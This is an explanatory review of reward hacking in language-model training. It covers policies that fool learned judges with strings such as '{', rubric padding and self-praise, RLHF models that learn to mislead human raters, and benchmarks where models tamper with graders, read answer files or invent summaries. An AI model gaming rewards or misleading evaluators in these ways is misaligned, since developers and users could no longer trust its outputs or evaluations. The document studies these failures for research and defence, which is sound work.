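Huang and colleagues showed how such flaws affect a full training run by training a policy on mathematics problems with a two-part grader. A rule-based checker graded each answer first, and a small language model then regraded every answer that the checker had rejected. With an off-the-shelf model as the second judge, the policy's average benchmark score reached 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rule-based checker alone.

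They then fine-tuned that second judge to make it more accurate. On the difficult answers left over by the rules, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. In training, however, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations, while the gold label, from GPT-4o, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to output a single character such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The policy trained against the less accurate original judge did not do this. The best benchmark score for the policy trained against the fine-tuned judge was 55.6, barely better than with rules alone.

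The original judge was also unsound. When the researchers fed it meaningless symbols directly, it accepted them 23.6 percent of the time, compared with 29.5 percent for the fine-tuned version. They suspect their policy was too weak to find the flaws.

Lyu and colleagues retested both judges under more controlled conditions. An ordinary policy hardly ever produces these strings, so they first fine-tuned the policy on examples that included some. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in one. The more accurate judge correctly graded 97.9 percent of the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3 percent for the other judge. But it accepted "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the other.

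Before training, the policy solved about 17 percent of the hard problems. With the more accurate judge, a lone "{" earned nearly four times as much reward as an honest attempt. With the less accurate judge, "{" earned slightly less than an honest attempt, although "Thought process:" was still rewarded 37 percent of the time. Whether a string earned more than an honest attempt depended on how its acceptance rate compared with the policy's success rate, which a judge's overall accuracy does not show.

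Judges that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were harder to exploit. When Huang and colleagues trained a policy against xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the gold label throughout. They suggest that written reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit because a phrase like "I know the answer is correct" can influence the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

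### Goblins and long web pages

When a judge scores style, a flaw may not look like an error. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. Months later, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

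The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times the rate per response elsewhere. During training, these mentions increased by almost the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them, although the reward applied only to the latter. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as training data reinforced the habit. The company removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning goblins to its coding tool.

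A reviewer would not have rejected any single answer for mentioning a goblin. OpenAI could see the flaw, a slight preference for goblins, only by comparing many outputs, and by then training had turned it into a habit.

The Qwen Team used *static* judges to grade web pages from screenshots alone or from screenshots and source code. *The Verification Horizon* reports that a static judge given both ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41 percent of individual head-to-head comparisons. Because training depends on scores for individual answers, the judge was less suited to it than the rank correlation suggested.

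Policies trained against static judges wrote longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. The team then built an *interactive* judge. A model plans a list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form, a browser carries them out, and a judge scores the recorded result. With this judge, test scores were higher and code length stayed stable. The team thinks this is because the reward now depends on what the page does when someone uses it. Hiding the code can't explain the improvement, because the interactive judge also receives the source code. To save money, the model plans all its actions in advance, so the judge could still miss a fault that none of them triggers.

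### When people are the judges

A reward model fitted to human choices can inherit human weaknesses, so a policy that exploits the model may also mislead people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small language models of the time. The models either answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and could earn more by judging correctly.

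People approved of the models' outputs 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. For programs, it rose by 18.3 points. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and to write less readable programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

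A follow-up by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, cast serious doubt on how far this applies to normal training. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story, so these models could only reward an argument for sounding convincing. The policy saw only a shortened version, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question, so it could not learn to be right. Wen told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

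Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three experiments with a newer model and gave both the policy and the judge the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they used the newer model but cut the same text from the story again, though accuracy then barely improved, so the missing text was not the only cause of the hacking. They did not repeat the human part of the study. The original measurements still show that a policy can become better at fooling people after training against a judge that cannot check the facts, but they are weak evidence about judges that can check them.

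*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80 percent of a model's responses after RLHF, but on one of the benchmarks, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language became more frequent.

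## How do policies exploit scoring rules and rubrics?

A policy can exploit a reward even when every verdict behind it is correct, because the scoring rule that turns those verdicts into a number may give the wrong behaviour the highest score. The simplest such rule, used in many of the rewards described so far, gives 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else.

### Guessing under pass-or-fail scoring

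Suppose a policy doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses a date at random, it will be right about once in 365 tries, so its expected reward is 1/365. If it answers "I don't know", its reward is 0. Guessing earns slightly more on average because a wrong date isn't penalized.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a grader scores every response 1 or 0 and gives abstentions 0. They use this to explain why language models still produce confident falsehoods, known as *hallucinations*, after training meant to reduce them. When they asked one leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

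"Why Language Models Hallucinate" applies its argument about guessing mainly to benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it covers, including SWE-bench, give no credit for "I don't know". A training reward scored the same way also favours guessing, because a guess has some chance of earning credit.

The remedy they recommend is a penalty for wrong answers. If the designer wants the policy to answer only when its confidence is above *t*, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, while a right answer earns 1 and an abstention 0. A policy with confidence *c* that answers can then expect:

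c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when the policy's confidence c is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) A policy that is 60 percent confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it does better to abstain. At 80 percent confidence it can expect +0.2, so it should answer.

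The advantage formula from the first section shows how this changes training. Suppose the policy responds to a hard question eight times, with one correct guess, four wrong guesses and three abstentions.

| Answer | Pass-or-fail reward | Advantage | Reward with a penalty of 3 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One right guess | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +1.44 |
| Four wrong guesses | 0 | −0.38 | −3 | −0.98 |
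| Three abstentions | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.83 |

Under pass-or-fail scoring, training discourages an honest "I don't know" as much as a wrong date, and the average guess gets an advantage of +0.23. With the penalty for wrong answers, the average guess gets an advantage of −0.50, and training makes abstaining more likely.

A penalty for wrong answers can also make a policy abstain too often. If it abstains in all eight answers to a question, every reward is 0 and it learns nothing from that question. A policy that starts out weak might therefore stop attempting hard questions before it has learned to solve any.

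The right threshold also depends on how much harm a mistake does, which varies by use. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each question, as some school exams state their marking scheme. A single policy can then be the best at every threshold by adjusting how cautious it is. If the threshold is hidden, the policy has to use the same level of caution for every question.

### Rewarding honest confidence

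Instead of choosing a threshold, a designer can ask the policy to state how likely its answer is to be right, and reward it for stating this accurately. Not every formula that looks suitable works. Suppose the penalty is the plain difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The *Brier score* uses the square of that difference instead. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the average penalties are:

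| Stated confidence | Plain difference | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that the policy gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The plain difference is not, because the policy does best by reporting certainty.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If the true probability is *p* and the policy states *q*, the expected penalty is:

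p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The policy can't change the last term by misreporting its confidence, and the first term is smallest when q = p.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with the Brier penalty subtracted in both cases. If the policy states its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with an 80 percent chance earns 0.64. The policy therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

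Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a policy could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive no penalty. The same exploit works if the designer keeps the point for a right answer but replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another proper rule. An honest answer with a 60 percent chance of being right then earns −0.07 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues show that their guarantee extends to proper rules with bounded penalties, but the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

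They tested the reward on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. For one set of questions, they removed some of the paragraphs needed to answer, so that the policy would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into ten confidence bands.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tasks |
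|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about paragraphs | Pass or fail | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Questions about paragraphs | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Pass or fail | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | With Brier penalty | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Rewarding honest confidence barely reduced accuracy. The reward seems to account for most of the improvement, because prompting the pass-or-fail policy to reason about its uncertainty only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34 on the paragraph questions. But an average gap of 21 or 25 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks is still large. On those tasks, the policy also tended to give incompatible answers confidences that added up to more than 100 percent.

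### Where the guarantee ends

In this proof, *p* is the probability that the grader marks the answer as right. If the grader makes mistakes, the policy learns to predict them. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 30 percent of wrong ones. An answer with a 60 percent chance of being right then has a 72 percent chance of being accepted. The policy does best by stating 72 percent confidence, which gives an expected reward of 0.72², or about 0.52. If the same judge accepts a meaningless string 90 percent of the time, the policy can submit that string with 90 percent confidence and expect a reward of 0.81. The scoring rule then rewards both the exploit and high confidence in it.

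The proof also assumes that the forecast doesn't affect what it predicts. That is reasonable when a policy states its confidence in an answer it has already given, but not when people or systems act on the forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high probability withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. In this setting, a forecast counts as honest if it is still accurate after readers have reacted to it.

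In one example, a forecast of a bank run affects the chance that the run happens. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are honest because each matches the chance of a run once the forecast is made. Under the Brier score, forecasting 10 percent has an average penalty of 0.09. Forecasting 100 percent raises the actual chance of a run to 94.6 percent and has an average penalty of only 0.054. The forecaster therefore scores best by exaggerating the danger and helping to cause the run.

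Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases like this, where the best-scoring forecast is not honest. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a designer can build a rule whose best-scoring forecast is as close to honest as desired. With more than two outcomes, this is impossible in general. Some training methods, such as repeatedly refitting the forecaster as if its forecasts had no effect, do lead to honest forecasts. But that may not help the bank, since 90 percent is also an honest forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest.

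### How a rubric becomes a reward

Confidence scores suit questions with one right answer. For medical advice or an explanation of a scientific topic, developers increasingly use rubrics, the weighted checklists described earlier. Criteria for good features have positive weights, and criteria for faults have negative ones. The usual formula is:

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of faults absent) / total weight

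The formula ignores the minus signs on the faults' weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

A scoring formula can give the worse answer a higher reward even when the judge makes no mistake. Suppose a question asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the peak age, 3 for mentioning loose ligaments and 1 for advising a visit to a doctor. A false medical claim has a weight of −1, and the formula gives 1 point to an answer that avoids false claims. A short, accurate answer that states only the age earns 6 of the 10 possible points, or 0.6. A long answer that meets all three positive criteria but also contains a false claim earns 9 points, or 0.9.

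The judge could also be wrong, for instance by crediting an answer for mentioning loose ligaments when the answer mentions only the elbow joint. A better judge would correct that mistake but would still give the inaccurate answer 0.9, so the two failures need different fixes.

### Judges that give too much credit

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from different companies regraded the answers using the same rubrics. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with this panel on about 92 percent of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science.

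Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weaker judge, the policy's responses did not meet most of the rubric criteria they were newly getting credit for. With this judge, the medical policy's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge, it finished at 0.316.

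The judges made three kinds of error, each accounting for about a third of the 53,447 errors. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as if the answer had stated it, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. That makes it more likely that these mistakes come from rubric grading itself, and that a better judge will make fewer of them but the same kinds.

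With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked, as in the overoptimisation curve. Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to estimate when to stop training without a stronger judge. They add the rubric to the policy's prompt, sample answers, and measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, the gap reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score.

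### Rubrics that leave things out

Mahmoud and colleagues then tested the rubrics themselves by asking the panel of three models to compare answers from the medical policy trained with the stronger judge with the starting model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it judged without the rubric.

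On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete, but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The rubrics help to explain this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a layout, and less than 9 percent rewarded correctness or avoiding faults. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share for correctness and avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Advice to see a doctor and similar disclaimers increased the most. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead.

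A stronger training judge reduced the decline in overall quality but didn't eliminate it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it fell by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science. Some of the remaining decline may come from judging errors, since the panel still rejected some of the credit the stronger judge gave.

There are two reasons to be careful with the comparison between judging with and without a rubric. First, the models judging without one were given different priorities, which happened to count against long answers. They were told to pay special attention to factual errors, to mark an answer with many items and several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one, and to give a separate score for conciseness. Second, no people rated the answers' overall quality.

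The evidence on accuracy is also more mixed than the ratings suggest. As answers met more of the criteria that reward content, they contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. A reader who wants thorough coverage might accept the extra false claims, though in medicine each one could matter.

The same pattern appeared more weakly on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5 percent of their weight to correctness and avoiding faults. The policy had not trained on those rubrics, so this result doesn't show whether training with more balanced ones would have prevented the decline. Even a complete rubric can be harmful. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *ImpossibleRubrics* that some generated rubrics score an unsupported answer at least as highly as an honest one.

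### Planting a bias on purpose

In ordinary training, several biases in a judge can act at once, and nobody knows exactly when the policy starts to exploit each one. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by adding biases deliberately. In its testbed, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against the rubric. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and answers with that feature get a bonus of 0.5. Because the two scores are separate, the researchers can see whether the policy is improving or just collecting the bonus.

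Researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on two kinds of task, with one of four planted biases at a time. Each bias gave a bonus to answers with a particular feature. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the point where the bonus had clearly raised the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking, instruction following | Start of hacking, medical questions |
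|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Praise for its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| A particular layout | Step 301 | Not exploited |

The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover. The policy might have found it in a longer run, so those two results don't show that the biases were safe.

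Policies started exploiting a feature earlier when it already tended to appear in good answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun. Self-praise was more common in poor answers during those steps, and the policy took more than 450 steps to exploit it. Within each kind of task, this early pattern correctly predicted the full order in which hacking started, although each kind had only three exploited runs to compare.

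Self-praise then did the most damage. On a test of instruction following, the policy trained without a planted bias scored 33.3, and the one rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7. On HealthBench, the scores were 47.4 and 36.1. Both self-praising policies ended up worse than the model they started from, which scored 31.7 on instruction following and 42.8 on HealthBench. A late start therefore doesn't guarantee a mild effect.

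A real judge's preference may be much smaller and less consistent than a perfectly consistent bonus of 0.5. When Wang, Hao and colleagues varied the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0, hacking began sooner with a larger bonus, but features that went with good answers still came first. That order is probably more useful to a designer than the exact steps in the table.

### Rubric Dropout

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make rubrics harder to exploit without changing the judge or the criteria. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from the reward. All answers to the same question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so they can be compared fairly. The judge still grades the full list in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

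Dropout is meant to stop a trick for satisfying one criterion from earning a reward every time. But it doesn't reduce the trick's average reward relative to that of honest improvement. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 10 points, one through a single criterion worth 10 points and the other through ten criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of removal, both leads average 5 points. The first answer's lead is either 0 or 10, while the second's stays between 3 and 7 about nine times in ten. Dropout therefore makes the reward for narrow advantages much noisier, which may slow the policy in learning them. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not as an established mechanism.

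They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge that played no part in training. Both judges graded the policy every 20 steps on separate benchmarks with their own rubrics. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600. Scores are percentages, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's.

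| | Medicine, full rubric | Medicine, about half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, about half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Stronger judge's highest score in the run | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |

Dropout narrowed the gap between the judges, by a lot in science and a little in medicine. It mostly slowed the decline in the stronger judge's score after its peak. In science, that score still fell 16.4 points by step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. But for the smallest model (1.7 billion parameters), the gap in medicine grew from 50.0 to 52.5. Dropping about 60 percent of the criteria left the 8-billion-parameter medical policy slightly worse off than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

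The medical results are less secure than the science results. Nearly every figure comes from a single training run. The researchers repeated ordinary dropout only with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1. The policy without dropout scored 23.2, so one run showed a clear gain and the other showed none. The 3.1-point difference between the two runs is larger than the 1.9-point gain for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it too needs repeating.

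Dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric reward the same feature. If three do, and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group together. This raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six main comparisons. However, the largest gain used the weaker of the two repeated medical runs as its baseline, and ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher in the earlier pair of runs.

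Neither version adds new criteria to the rubric, so if no existing criterion penalises padding or false claims, a random selection of the criteria won't penalise them either.

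## Do more capable policies exploit flawed rewards more?

Most of the training experiments described so far used small policies, with 8 billion parameters or fewer. A designer needs to know whether a stronger policy would exploit the same flaws more, and "more" can mean several things that people often run together:

- Stronger policies exploit flaws more often.
- Stronger policies use more elaborate exploits.
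- Exploits by stronger policies do more damage to the true objective.
- Policies exploit flaws only when a task is too hard for them to solve honestly.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. The claim about difficulty weighs against the claim about frequency, because a stronger policy can solve more of a fixed set of tasks honestly, which leaves fewer where cheating is the only way to score well.

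### The car that learned not to merge

The most direct test is to keep a flawed reward fixed and train policies of different strength on it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt did this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), using four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards and paired each with a true reward that training never used. They mainly measured strength by the size of the policy's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

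In one of the traffic simulations, the policy controls a car joining a busy motorway. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards a high average speed, which seems nearly equivalent. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road and leave it there.

An invented example shows why this earns a higher reward. Suppose there are 20 cars and a kilometre of road. If the car merges, every car drives at 20 metres per second and takes 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed, counting the stopped car as zero, rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. But if the stopped car's journey takes ten minutes in total, the average journey time rises from 50 to 68 seconds.

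With five of the nine flawed rewards, the true reward fell as networks grew. In four of those five, the policy switched to a different strategy at some network size, and the proxy reward suddenly jumped and the true reward dropped. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Extrapolating the true reward from smaller networks would not have warned a designer of the drop. Checking the correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have helped much either, since it was strong in most cases.

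A wrong reward can also be harmless. In one Riverraid experiment, the reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, whereas the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so both rewards rose. Even so, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

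Another Riverraid reward punished jerky movement too lightly. Larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training made it rise at first and then fall, so optimisation pressure exposed a flaw that extra capability had not.

Whether a result counts as damage depends on what the true reward includes. In the epidemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This result counted as a failure because the true reward also included the political unpopularity of restricting people before they could see many infections. Someone who cared only about health and the economy would call it an improvement.

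The experiment shows that a reward can work for weak policies and fail for strong ones, and that the change can come without warning. But the policies were small networks in simulators, and the researchers chose the flaws, so five in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards go wrong.

### A strong policy or a weak judge?

With a learned judge, hacking may depend on both the policy's capability and the judge's. The gap between them may matter most, in which case hacking gets worse as the policy catches up with its judge. In debate experiments covered later, a weakened judge was hacked faster, which is some evidence for this view. Alternatively, the judge's own quality may matter most, regardless of which policy it is grading.

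Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by crossing policies with judges in 12 pairings. The policies were Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school mathematics for at least 150 steps. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward came from how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was correct.

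To compare judges that started with different error rates, Wang measured how much each policy raised a judge's error rate as a share of the most it could rise. If a judge accepted 20 percent of wrong answers before training and 60 percent afterwards, its error rate had risen by 40 of a possible 80 points, so the judge was half fooled. The table covers the four judges that graded both policies. The middle columns give the average share for steps 101 to 150, and the last two give the typical step at which the judge was half fooled.

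| Judge | Fooled by 0.5B policy | Fooled by 1.5B policy | Half fooled by 0.5B policy | Half fooled by 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 97% | Step 19 | Step 21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 80% | Step 39 | Step 46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 82% | 65% | Step 26 | Step 37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 41% | Step 192 | Step 90 |

The choice of Qwen judge affects the result far more than the choice of policy. With three of the four judges, the larger policy was a little slower to fool the judge. The exception is the strongest judge. The figure of 192 for that judge is an estimate, because three of the four runs with the smaller policy ended before the judge was half fooled. At a lower threshold of 30 percent, the two policies took about the same time with that judge.

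Wang chose two comparisons before running most of the experiments. In the first, the 0.5B policy trained against the 3B Qwen judge, and the 1.5B policy against the 7B one. The smaller policy was further behind its judge, so if the gap determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3B judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7B judge. Instead, it was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. In the second comparison, the 0.5B policy trained against the 1.5B judge, and the 1.5B policy against the 3B judge. The pairing with the larger gap again failed first, at step 19 compared with step 37.

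Across the 12 pairings, policies tended to hack a judge more deeply when it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wang measured this skill before training as the chance that the judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Its correlation with the final depth of hacking was −0.69 (95 percent interval −0.94 to −0.14). The capability gap had a weaker correlation of −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the difference between the two correlations could also be zero, so 12 pairings cannot settle which account is right. The pairings also share judges and policies, which makes them less informative than 12 separate experiments.

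One sign in the data suggests that capability does matter. Each of the four judges in the table was set to pass 80 percent of right answers. Before any training against them, all four accepted a larger share of wrong answers from the bigger policy than from the smaller one. The 7B judge, for example, accepted 22 percent of the bigger policy's wrong answers and 16 percent of the smaller policy's. A policy that is better at maths makes mistakes that look more like correct work. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the final sum, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

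How much accuracy fell also depended on the judge. Training against the 1.5B judge lowered the smaller policy's accuracy on new problems from 33 to 9 percent and the larger policy's from 61 to 43 percent. With the 7B judge, both policies' accuracy stayed level. None of the 12 pairings raised accuracy by more than 4 percentage points, while training the larger policy on correct labels raised it by 5.4 points.

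This is mildly encouraging for designers, who can choose a better judge. But parameter count is a poor guide to a judge's quality. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three model families ended up being fooled 37 to 85 percent of the time. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It had 0.6 billion parameters and solved the problems about as well as the policy it graded, so Wang's experiment provides little evidence about policies that are clearly more capable than their judges.

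### Cheating rates in current models

Most of the evidence on larger models comes from a different kind of study, in which researchers give finished models tasks that contain a shortcut and count how many models take it.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as analysing server logs or training a small classifier. Every task could be solved honestly. Thaman's software searched the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including tampering with the grader, faking intermediate results and reading files that contain the answers. A run could count as an exploit even if its final answer was right.

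DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The two models share the same architecture and initial training, but developers then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Their success rates were fairly close, at 77.8 and 81.2 percent, so general ability alone is unlikely to explain the 23-fold difference in exploitation. Reinforcement learning is the most likely cause, but this is unproven because the rest of their later training also differed.

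Results for the other models also give little support to a simple link between capability and exploitation. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded on similar shares of tasks (88.5 and 87.9 percent), but Opus 4.5 had no recorded exploits, while o3 had them in 11.8 percent of runs. Thaman ran only 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks per model, which is enough to distinguish the exploit rates of those two but not to rank models whose rates differ by a fraction of a point.

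Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied specification gaming in tasks beyond programming. In one of their eight settings, a customer-service model must give every customer a link for rating it, and gaming means withholding the link more often from angry customers. In another, a sales model can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In a third, a model must summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and gaming means inventing a summary for that file.

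The study compared four pairs of models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more in every pair, by 32 to 170 percent. These are relative increases, so a 32 percent rise would turn a rate of 10 percent into 13.2 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent elsewhere. Capability explains part of the increase, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Reward-seeking that grows during training, which the next section describes, may explain another part.

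Giving a model more time to reason had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models, and all six gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning. In the sales setting, more reasoning made the Claude models cheat less and made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more.

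### Impossible tasks, hidden tests and sealed repositories

Three studies of programming tasks reached three different conclusions about whether more capable models exploit flawed rewards more. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the instructions. In a simple case, the instructions ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often it cheats.

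More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best performer on the original tasks, passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed a single expected value. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Agents built 30 programs from scratch, from a small data parser to an operating system. Visible tests checked each feature separately, and hidden tests checked the same features in combination. The benchmark measures reward hacking as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones, so they scored higher on this measure.

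That measure also counts honest failures. A model can have a large gap because it memorises the visible tests, as one agent did by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs. It can also have one because it tried its best but built features that don't work together. Someone studying dishonesty would want to separate these cases, but someone designing a reward might not, because the visible tests would reward both.

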